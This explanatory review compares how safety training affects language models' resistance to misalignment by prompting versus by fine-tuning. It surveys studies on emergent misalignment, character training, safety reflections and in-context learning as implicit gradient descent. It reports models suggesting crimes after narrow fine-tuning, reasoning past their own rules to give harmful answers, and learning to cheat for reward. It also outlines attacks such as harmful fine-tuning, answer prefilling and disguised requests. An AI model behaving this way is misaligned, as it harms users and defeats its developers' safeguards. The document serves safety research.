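# Why resistance to misalignment by prompting and by fine-tuning can differ: the competing explanations

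## Two ways to undo safety training: prompts and weight changes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through safety training before release. This is any training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well. People can still make a safety-trained model misbehave in two main ways. They can add material that pushes it towards harmful behaviour to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Or they can train the model further, which changes the model itself. A model that resists one method well may give way easily to the other. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this mismatch, and these lead to different expectations about which defences will work.

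### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for". Using a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. An answer is built from many such draws, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one another time.

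These probabilities depend on two kinds of numbers: weights and activations. Weights, also called parameters, are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The leading models have more than a trillion of them, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of ways to retrain models with fewer resources. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes from its weights and the input text, so they differ from one text to the next.

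Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with suitable responses. The last stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of responses to the same request, one accepted and one rejected, and makes the accepted one more probable. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks how to embezzle money. The accepted response is a refusal, and the rejected one starts to explain fake expense reports. Safety training can use either of the later two stages. In both, it makes some answers less probable and others more probable. The function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities never outputs exactly zero, so a harmful answer becomes improbable but remains possible.

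Researchers often measure how improbable an answer is by its negative log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability with the sign reversed. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an unwanted answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The answer has a probability of 0.18 and a negative log-likelihood of 1.71. If safety training cuts the first token's probability to 0.005 and doesn't change the other two, the answer's probability falls to 0.0018 and its negative log-likelihood rises to 6.32. A hundredfold fall in probability always adds 4.61, whatever the starting probability. Pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning reduce this same quantity, averaged over tokens, so it can describe the effect of training on an answer as well as the effect of a prompt that makes the answer more likely.

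### Prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants a model to sort film reviews into good and bad can put a few sorted reviews at the top of the prompt, and the model will usually continue in the same way. This change of behaviour in response to examples in the prompt, with the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. Each worked example, a question with its answer, is called a shot. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the examples change only the context and the activations. A new conversation without the examples therefore starts from the old behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin also note that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's performance, apparently because the examples mostly convey what the task is and what form the output should take.

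Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. At each step of this process, called gradient descent, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes the loss (the average negative log-likelihood of the answers) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The change affects every later conversation, even though the examples don't appear again, until someone retrains the model or restores the earlier weights. Anyone who can use a chatbot can write a prompt, but fine-tuning requires a copy of the weights or a developer that offers it as a service.

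The computing cost is lower than the size of the models suggests. The most common economy is low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. For each such matrix W, the method uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers, while a rank-1 addition needs only one column and one row, 8,192 numbers in all. For a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion weights, Thinking Machines put the whole rank-1 addition at 3 million parameters, less than a twentieth of one per cent of the model. On instruction and reasoning datasets of small to medium size, low-rank fine-tuning performed as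 well as training all the weights, provided that the addition had enough capacity for the data. Defences against fine-tuning therefore have to reckon with very small changes to a model as well as large ones.

### Bad answers to innocent questions

"Misbehaviour" can mean two things. The more familiar is harmful compliance, in which a model answers a question that it should refuse. The other is emergent misalignment, in which a model exposed to bad examples from one narrow domain misbehaves broadly on unrelated questions, even innocent ones. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables, but the fine-tuned model's first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting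 a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned without removing its refusals, and the reverse can also happen. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared models fine-tuned on insecure code, the setting in which they had first reported broad misalignment, with models fine-tuned to stop refusing. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests but gave misaligned answers on many unrelated topics. The models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment.

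Training a model to refuse also seems to offer uneven protection against emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated their fine-tuning experiments on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful queries. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made it about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version. They also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs instead of showing it answers to copy. When they rewarded wrong answers, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Because the effect of refusal training varied with the method, a result about refusals cannot substitute for a result about emergent misalignment, or the reverse.

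Definitions vary as well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for changes caused by fine-tuning. It requires both the question and the bad content to lie outside the training domain, and it measures refusals and general ability separately so that a model that has only become less competent does not count as misaligned. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to the effects of prompts, since bad examples in a prompt can make a model give bad answers to unrelated questions without changing its weights. Comparing prompting with fine-tuning requires this broader definition.

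### Prompt resistance, weight resistance and the gap between them

Prompt resistance is how much misaligning material in the prompt a model withstands before it misbehaves at a set rate. Weight resistance is how much misaligning fine-tuning, or other change to its weights, it withstands before it misbehaves at a set rate. Both depend on the misbehaviour in question, so a model has one pair of values for harmful compliance and another for emergent misalignment. The resistance gap concerns what a particular safety training adds:

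resistance gap = gain in prompt resistance − gain in weight resistance

A gain is the increase in resistance from before that safety training to after it. A model may have been hard to fine-tune into misbehaviour from the start, and that earlier resistance doesn't count as a gain. If we ignore training that lowers resistance, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Weight resistance rises | Weight resistance stays the same |
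|---|---|---|
| **Prompt resistance rises** | Both routes become harder, though perhaps by very different amounts | Attacks by prompt become harder; fine-tuning undoes the model as easily as before |
| **Prompt resistance stays the same** | Fine-tuning becomes harder; the old prompts still work | Neither route becomes harder |

The top right-hand cell matters most for models whose weights the developer publishes. Tests that only prompt the model would show an improvement, while anyone with a copy of the weights could remove the safety training as easily as before.

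The "set rate" in these definitions usually comes from sampling many answers and having another language model grade them. Domingues and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Such rates depend on the judge and the cut-off, and they can miss early changes, because misaligned answers must become fairly common before they turn up in a sample. Betley and colleagues therefore also tracked the log-probability of misaligned choices every ten training steps while fine-tuning an open model from Alibaba on code. The log-probabilities moved quickly at first whether the code was secure or insecure, so this early movement was not evidence of misalignment. The two sets of models diverged only after about 40 steps, when misaligned choices grew steadily more probable in those trained on insecure code.

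The size of the gap between prompt resistance and weight resistance is harder still to measure, because researchers generally count the first in shots and the second in training steps or examples. Suppose that before safety training, a model reaches a chosen rate of misbehaviour after 4 shots (bad examples in the prompt) or 20 steps of fine-tuning, and that after safety training it takes 64 shots or 25 steps. The gains are 60 shots and 5 steps, which can't be subtracted from each other because the units differ. Ratios remove the units, and show a sixteenfold increase in prompt resistance and a 25% increase in weight resistance. But comparing the ratios assumes that doubling the shots is as large a change as doubling the steps. If misbehaviour grows with the logarithm of the number of shots and in direct proportion to the number of steps, the sixteenfold increase could reflect the smaller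 change in the model.

Training steps don't have a fixed size either. OpenAI reversed the misalignment of a GPT-4o model with just 30 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, using four examples per step. According to Thinking Machines, each step in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used 512 sampled answers. Thinking Machines also found that the best learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step, is about ten times higher for low-rank fine-tuning than for training all the weights. Examples also differ in how strongly they affect a model, for reasons that have little to do with how harmful they are. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recast medical advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content, and emergent misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026)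 repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that apparently rapid realignment largely vanished once they controlled for response length.

The effect of putting harmful examples in a prompt also varies with their format, their number and the model. Liu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers in two forms, as examples of an assistant's replies and as documents to consult. The replies produced emergent misalignment about 30 percentage points more often than the documents, which had almost no effect. In the financial-advice version, the difference was greatest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as refusals became more common. Adding examples therefore does not always increase misbehaviour, at least of this kind. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no difference between the two forms.

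Comparisons within a single route are more reliable. If researchers use the same examples and settings before and after safety training, they can tell whether resistance to each route rose, and therefore which cell of the table applies. When both rise, they can't tell how large the gap is unless they measure the two routes on one scale, such as how far each lowers the negative log-likelihood of the same bad answers.

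### Four explanations

Why safety training would raise a model's resistance to prompts and its resistance to fine-tuning by different amounts is an open question. Even for the narrower problem of emergent misalignment after fine-tuning, Domingues and colleagues describe several competing explanations, each based on a different mix of models, data and training methods, so no one can test them against one another. Four explanations are relevant to the difference between the two kinds of resistance.

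One explanation starts from the idea that in-context learning works like gradient descent, so that examples in a prompt change the model's computation much as a little training on them would. If so, resistance to misalignment by prompting and by fine-tuning should be related, and any gap between them would have to come from ways in which in-context learning differs from gradient descent.

Another explanation is that prompts and fine-tuning may disturb the first few tokens of a response to different degrees. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes the model's output probabilities mainly over those tokens, enough to begin a refusal.

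*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, or characters with stable traits, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this persona account, a prompt would affect which persona answers in one conversation, while fine-tuning would affect which persona answers by default.

The last explanation concerns the attacks used in adversarial training, in which developers expose a model to attacks and train it to withstand them. If all those attacks are prompts, the model may gain little protection against changes to its weights.

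## Evidence that prompt resistance and weight resistance come apart

All four explanations assume that resistance to prompting and resistance to fine-tuning can differ. The most direct test is to take models that differ only in their earlier alignment training, attack each with both prompts and fine-tuning, and see whether the training helped equally against both. Few researchers have done this. Most have tested only one kind of attack, and some have mainly measured how models behave without an attack, which doesn't reliably predict resistance.

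### Good behaviour by default

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the portrayal of AI in pre-training text affects how a model behaves. It compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pre-trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, which described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

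The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. On scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with extra examples of well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios outside the documents, the figures were 40% and 6%, so the second model had learned more than the right answers to particular questions. All four models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training, and much of the difference remained. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the first model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the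 second 9%.

None of this pre-training protected the models from harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, and every model became emergently misaligned on every dataset. The rates varied, but no kind of pre-training did consistently better than the others. The benefit of the pre-training was fairly durable under harmless fine-tuning, however. After more than 700 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the models mostly kept their original misalignment rates.

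Each model received the full course of harmful fine-tuning, so a model that took longer to reach the same state would look no different at the end. The result is therefore good evidence against lasting protection but weaker evidence against a delay. Because pre-training is expensive, there was also only one model for each kind of pre-training, so chance differences between training runs could hide a small effect.

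These results also don't show whether the better-behaved model would have withstood hostile prompts. The system prompts in the main comparisons ranged from bare instructions on how to answer to a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Tice and colleagues used a hostile prompt to check their questions on another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the prompt asked which option a misaligned AI would choose, GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned one 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% under the favourable prompt. But GPT-5.2 was correctly answering a question about misaligned AI, so this doesn't show that it became misaligned under pressure.

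Training can also improve a model's resistance to prompts without improving its default behaviour. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 3 billion weights on text in which about a tenth of the documents contained short first-person reflections on values. Another AI model wrote the reflections to fit a constitution, a document setting out the principles a model should follow. Some models were trained on the reflections throughout pre-training, and one only in the final stage. All of them resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) better than models trained without reflections, and the model trained on them late did at least as well as the one trained on them from the start. But in moral dilemmas the late-trained model chose no better than the models without reflections, while those trained on reflections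 throughout made clearly better choices.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) also improved defence against jailbreaks, this time by training small additions to a model on documents reflecting a constitution. The gains were largest in long conversations and against attacks spread over several turns, even though the training material contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks. Both results concern prompts and don't show whether the models would resist misalignment by fine-tuning.

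### Character training and the inertia objection

Character training teaches a model to keep a consistent personality across many situations. *Context Awareness*, a study from the ARENA 7.0 training programme in early 2026, examined whether this makes emergent misalignment harder to produce by fine-tuning. The study used 11 existing personas for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba. They included some with an obvious connection to safety, such as "goodness" and "loving", others with no obvious connection, such as "humour", "mathematical" and "poeticism", and one covertly malicious character. Each persona began as a list of traits with varied situations in which to apply them. Preference training taught the model to answer in character, and it was then fine-tuned on its own in-character reflections. The result was a low-rank addition to the original weights.

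The researchers kept this addition fixed and trained a second one on harmful advice. They used three datasets, on the same subjects as those of Tice and colleagues, and for each dataset they asked the model eight unrelated questions, 50 times each. An AI judge scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and answers scoring 30 or less counted as critically misaligned. Without character training, 7.0% of the 1,200 answers were critically misaligned. With character training, the rate ranged from 4.4% for the humour persona to 6.0% for the malicious one. The average alignment score rose from 80.0 to about 85 for every persona.

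Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. With 1,200 answers from each of two models, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so a fall from 7.0% to 6.0% could easily be chance. The fall to 4.4% is less likely to be. The 11 comparisons also share one baseline, which comes from a single fine-tuning run on each dataset. If those runs happened to produce unusually misaligned models, all 11 personas would look protective. The malicious persona's score also casts doubt on the judge. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the persona averaged 98.1 for alignment in a small test, although its traits included taking pleasure in causing harm. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may have missed harm that the persona was trained to conceal.

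On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, most personas were again protective, and the goodness and loving personas gave no critically misaligned answers in 1,200 attempts each. The sarcastic persona, however, increased misalignment. After harmful fine-tuning, 17.2% of its answers were critically misaligned, and its average alignment score was 65.9, compared with 85.0 for Llama without character training. The same persona had been mildly protective on Qwen. A commenter on the study suggested that a sarcastic character is already a plausible author of blatantly bad advice, since OpenAI's work on persona features had linked training on such advice to sarcasm. That would explain the result on Llama but not why Qwen differed.

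The commenters mainly objected that the study lacked a control. One said that any extra fine-tuning, whatever its content, might make a model slower to change under later fine-tuning, and proposed training a model on neutral, varied data for the same number of steps before the harmful fine-tuning. Another suspected that character training does more than this, by making a persona take more steps to displace, but doubted the researchers' theory that it teaches models to distinguish different kinds of message. The researchers agreed that the controls were missing. They said they were working on a "neutral constitution", with bland traits such as answering questions when asked, and were considering low-rank fine-tuning on unrelated data and ordinary safety training with a similar amount of compute. If the neutral constitution protected a model as well as goodness did, the protection would not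 depend on the content of the character.

A later experiment supplies part of such a control and also tests prompt resistance. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used character training to make gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, follow a constitution of five rules, including rules against causing harm and cheating in evaluations. Before this training, the model refused undisguised harmful requests but gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of those that the researchers had rewritten as mathematics problems. The character-trained models answered fewer of the rewritten requests, so their prompt resistance had risen, at least to this disguise.

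The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests in the same disguise, and tested them on requests not used in that training. Halfway through, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests and the original model to 82%. By the end, the rates were about equal, so character training had slowed the change but hadn't stopped it. Even when the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate reached 65%.

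Khursheed and colleagues also character-trained a model on a constitution without the rule against harm, and this slowed the harmful training about as much as including the rule did. This fits the inertia objection, because it suggests that the delay did not come specifically from learning not to cause harm. But the control isn't neutral. Its constitution still contained rules about honesty and cheating, so a general effect of learning good character would produce the same result.

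In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the written reasoning before the answer contained an argument that the rules did not cover the request, for instance because the weapon in question was small. The figure for the original model after the same training was 34%. The character-trained models had therefore not simply lost their rules. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not bring their rate of harmful answers close to its level before fine-tuning.

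The two studies measured different kinds of misbehaviour, which may be why these results look less encouraging than those from Qwen and Llama. *Context Awareness* measured how far bad behaviour spread to unrelated questions, while Khursheed and colleagues mostly measured the behaviour they had rewarded. Character training helped more when they did test for spread. After training that rewarded harmful answers, lying rose much less in the character-trained models than in the original one. After training in coding environments where models could gain rewards by cheating, the character-trained models also learned to cheat on coding tasks, but they cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in the training. Character training may be better at limiting the spread of bad behaviour than at stopping models from learning the rewarded behaviour.

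Other evidence on whether alignment training persists is mixed. According to Khursheed and colleagues, a 2026 study by Jagadeesh and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models given the same amount of other training, which inertia alone would not explain. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 110 billion weights that were trained on large numbers of alignment documents late in pre-training. They concluded that public evidence was too thin to show that this method can overcome the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI. Khursheed and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning data can erase the effects of such documents.

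Almost nothing is known about how character training affects prompt resistance in the Llama personas. A commenter on *Context Awareness* reported early results in which the loving persona resisted role-play jailbreaks better than both the ordinary Llama model and the goodness persona. The loving and goodness personas had performed equally well after harmful fine-tuning, and neither gave any critically misaligned answers. If the early results hold up, models that resist fine-tuning equally well can still differ in how well they resist prompts.

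### Protection that depends on who controls the fine-tuning

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results against both prompting and fine-tuning. Its method inserts a short safety reflection into the pre-training text after every hundred words or so. Each reflection labels the preceding passage as safe or unsafe, and the document ends if the passage is unsafe. A model trained on this text learns to check what it has just written and stop if it is unsafe. The researchers added reflections to the instruction-tuning data in the same way, so that the model would keep using them in conversation.

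Researchers used reflections in pre-training a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then compared it with two others of the same size. One had ordinary pre-training and safety training. The other was SafeLM, for which earlier researchers had filtered and rewritten unsafe pre-training data. All three refused nearly all direct harmful requests, so a test with only those requests would have shown no clear difference. The researchers then tried two attacks that leave the weights unchanged. One searches automatically for text that makes a request more likely to succeed, and the other writes the beginning of the model's answer for it. The model with reflections had the lowest attack success rate in every test. Even when an attacker forced it to start a harmful answer, it could still label the passage unsafe and stop.

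Harmful fine-tuning raised the attack success rate above 75% for both comparison models, but only to 7% for the model with reflections. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which can also weaken refusals, that model's rate was zero. These figures depend on two conditions. For all three models, the researchers mixed a small amount of the original instruction-tuning data into the new fine-tuning data. For the model with reflections, they also changed the chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a conversation, so that every answer opened with the marker for a reflection. This made the model begin with a safety check even if fine-tuning had made it less likely to do so.

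Without either condition, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 20.75% after the mathematics problems and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. The 79.5% rate is about as bad as those of the comparison models. Because the researchers removed both conditions together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose both because it controls the training data and the template, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

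Under the same protective conditions, including reflections in pre-training did increase resistance to harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also tested a model that had seen reflections only during instruction tuning. The two models held up equally well after harmless fine-tuning. As harmful fine-tuning went on, the model without reflections in pre-training soon stopped using them, while the other kept using them for longer.

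In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues found that prompt resistance and weight resistance rose and fell together. They built an artificial world of compounds and health effects and trained models with 135 million weights on statements about it. The models were meant to say what a compound does but refuse to reveal which compounds cause a given harm. The researchers tested each model by writing the start of its answer for it, and separately tested it after harmless fine-tuning.

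| Treatment of the pre-training data | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removing statements about how to cause harm | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting those statements in a safer form | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removing every statement that mentions a harmful effect | near zero | near zero |
| Removing statements about how to cause harm and adding reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

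The same two methods were weakest against both prompting and fine-tuning, and the same two were strongest. Removing every mention of harmful effects worked because the models no longer had the knowledge to misuse, but it also cut their accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. Partial removal (first row) failed because the models could work out which compounds cause a harm from statements about what each compound does, so either attack could still bring out that knowledge. However, the fine-tuning in this experiment was harmless, and harmful fine-tuning can be much worse, as the 1.7-billion-weight model shows.

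### How the results fit the four outcomes

A study can be placed in one of the four outcomes only if it reports results for both prompting and fine-tuning. Most of these studies report only one, which leaves two outcomes possible.

| Study | Prompt resistance | Weight resistance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | No hostile prompts in the main comparisons | No lasting gain against harmful fine-tuning | Weight resistance stays the same; prompt resistance unknown |
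| *Context Awareness*, most personas | Only a commenter's early result | Higher | Weight resistance rises; prompt resistance unknown |
| *Context Awareness*, sarcasm on Llama | Unknown | Lower | Outside the four outcomes |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Higher against disguised requests | Slower change, similar end point | Both rise, but the gain in weight resistance is small |
| Li and colleagues, developer controls fine-tuning and template | Higher | Much higher | Both rise |
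| Li and colleagues, attacker controls both | Higher | Little or no gain against harmful fine-tuning | Prompt resistance rises; weight resistance stays about the same |
| Minder and colleagues; Lowet and Kurzeja | Higher | Unknown | Prompt resistance rises; weight resistance unknown |

Only Khursheed and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured resistance to both prompting and fine-tuning on the same models before and after a change in alignment training. A comparison of 65 models under input attacks and weight tampering adds similar evidence. The model with safety reflections shows the clearest gap. When an attacker controlled it, it kept its advantage against prompts but lost nearly all of it against harmful fine-tuning. This is a single case, with a small model and a method that depends on one particular habit.

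The size of the gap remains unknown even there. Li and colleagues reported how often attacks of a set strength succeeded, not how strong an attack had to be to succeed. Khursheed and colleagues used the same questions and judge for both routes, which makes the results easier to compare, but their disguise worked only 8% of the time on the original model, leaving little room for improvement. Measuring the gap would require testing each route at a range of attack strengths. Studies of many-shot prompting have done this for prompts, before and after safety training. For fine-tuning, Khursheed and colleagues' halfway measurement showed a delay from character training that was no longer visible at the end, so a single final test would have missed it.

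## In-context learning as implicit gradient descent

A model can often learn a task from the same examples whether they appear in its prompt or in its training data. If this is because in-context learning works like gradient descent, safety training that makes a model harder to misalign by prompting should also make it harder to misalign by fine-tuning. The argument that in-context learning works this way begins with the algebra of attention, the part of a language model through which earlier text affects later text.

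### How attention can act like a training step

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and each block updates that vector in two stages. An attention layer adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result for each token separately.

The attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, and a query vector for the current token. The dot product of the query and a key (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) measures how well they match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive proportions that add up to one, and the layer outputs a mixture of the values in those proportions.

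The link to training appears if we leave out softmax. Let k₁, k₂ and so on be the keys of the tokens in the examples, u₁, u₂ and so on their values, and q the query vector of the question at the end of the prompt. The examples then contribute

u₁(k₁·q) + u₂(k₂·q) + … = (u₁k₁ᵀ + u₂k₂ᵀ + …)q

Each term such as u₁k₁ᵀ is an outer product, a column of numbers multiplied by a row to give a matrix. The examples therefore add a matrix to the one the layer would apply to q without them.

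A training step adds a matrix of the same form. Take a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and train it on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on with targets y₁, y₂ and so on. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by

ΔW = e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + …

where each e is the layer's error on that example, y − Wx, multiplied by a scaling factor that includes the learning rate. The two sums match if the keys are the training inputs and the values are the scaled errors.

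Suppose the rule to learn is y = 2x, and the prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) before asking about x = 3. A model with a single weight, starting at zero, has errors of 2 and 4. With a scaling factor of 0.2, one training step adds 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2 to the weight, and the model then predicts 2 × 3 = 6. An attention layer without softmax can produce the same prediction without changing any weights. If its keys are the inputs, 1 and 2, and its values are the scaled targets, 0.4 and 0.8, then for x = 3 it returns 0.4 × (1×3) + 0.8 × (2×3) = 6.

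With softmax attention, the match to gradient descent is only approximate. The attention weights must sum to one, so an extra example reduces the weight on the others instead of just adding a term.

### The first tests

Two studies that first appeared in 2022 based an account of in-context learning on this algebra. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed how to choose the weights of an attention layer without softmax so that its output exactly matches one gradient step on a linear regression problem. They then trained small transformers from scratch on such problems, usually with ten examples of a new random rule each time, to see whether training would find the same solution. With a single layer it did, and the trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of a gradient step, even on inputs of a different scale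 from those in training. The researchers still expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

In the other study, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) looked for the same relation in ordinary language models. They gave two pre-trained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, up to 32 examples of each of six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They kept the fine-tuning as close as possible to prompting by using the same examples in the same order, once each, and changing only the weights that produce keys and values.

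Of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. Prompting and fine-tuning also shifted the attention layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger.

The overlap in answers is weaker evidence than it looks. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all questions correctly with examples in its prompt, so it would be expected to answer about that share of the questions fine-tuning corrected, even if the two methods were unrelated. It answered 91.8% of them correctly. On several other tasks the overlap was higher than overall accuracy, though the questions that fine-tuning corrects may be easier than average. The two methods also differed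 greatly in strength, since fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy on the same reviews from 70.5% to only 73.9%, compared with 92.7% with examples in the prompt.

### An exact equivalence for one question at a time

Later work kept softmax and still found an exact result. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the first weight matrix of the block's feed-forward network. Let W be that matrix, v the output of the attention layer for the question without the examples, and δ the shift in that output that the examples cause. With the examples in the prompt, the feed-forward network receives v + δ. Without them it receives v, but it produces the same result if W changes by

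ΔW = (Wδ)vᵀ / |v|²

where |v|² is the squared length of v. The check takes one line. Since vᵀv = |v|², multiplying ΔW by v gives Wδ, and so (W + ΔW)v = W(v + δ). The change has rank 1, like the smallest additions in low-rank fine-tuning. Of all the changes to W that satisfy this equation, it is also the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

If W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, the formula becomes δvᵀ/|v|². Take v = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then, writing the matrix row by row,

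ΔW = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

The changed matrix W + ΔW turns v into (1, 1), which is the required v + δ. But for another question, represented by (0, 1), ΔW gives (0, 0), so it has no effect, although the examples may well affect the model's answer to that question. If they shift its representation by (1, 0), reproducing the shift requires a different ΔW, [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

Adding the two patches gives one matrix that works for both questions, but that matrix also determines the shift for every other question. It must shift a question represented by (1, 1) by (1, 1), even if the examples would have shifted it differently. Attention with softmax is not linear, so the real shifts generally won't add up this way. The theorem guarantees a patch for each question, but Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed weight change generally can't reproduce a prompt's effect exactly.

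Others have extended the result to more realistic networks. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, proved it for any token position and any block, with a different patch for each position, and checked it on linear regression. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, covered designs such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and all of a model's layers at once. They prompted Gemma 3 for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot. A patched copy without the prompt gave nearly identical token probabilities, but they had to recompute the patches for every new token. They also note that infinitely many other weight changes would have produced the same output.

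These theorems are exact, but they explain little about learning. The result of Dherin and colleagues holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network that can't learn from examples. They also describe the patches as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that this is partly a matter of algebra, since any series of changes to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss. Their better evidence comes from a transformer trained on linear regression, where the patches and actual fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. This experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of language models.

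### Does prompting resemble fine-tuning in real language models?

The safety argument is that examples in a prompt act like a change in the weights, and that this change resembles the one that fine-tuning on the same examples would make. If so, a model that resists misalignment by one method should resist it by the other. The theorems establish the first claim, for one question at a time, but they don't establish whether the change resembles fine-tuning.

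One objection is that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not standard gradient descent, which averages the errors on all the examples before each step. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue formally that if a training method were equivalent to in-context learning, reordering the examples would change the results of both by the same amount. They put eight examples in a prompt in ten different orders and found that the output probabilities of Meta's LLaMA-7B varied with the order, which standard gradient descent can't reproduce.

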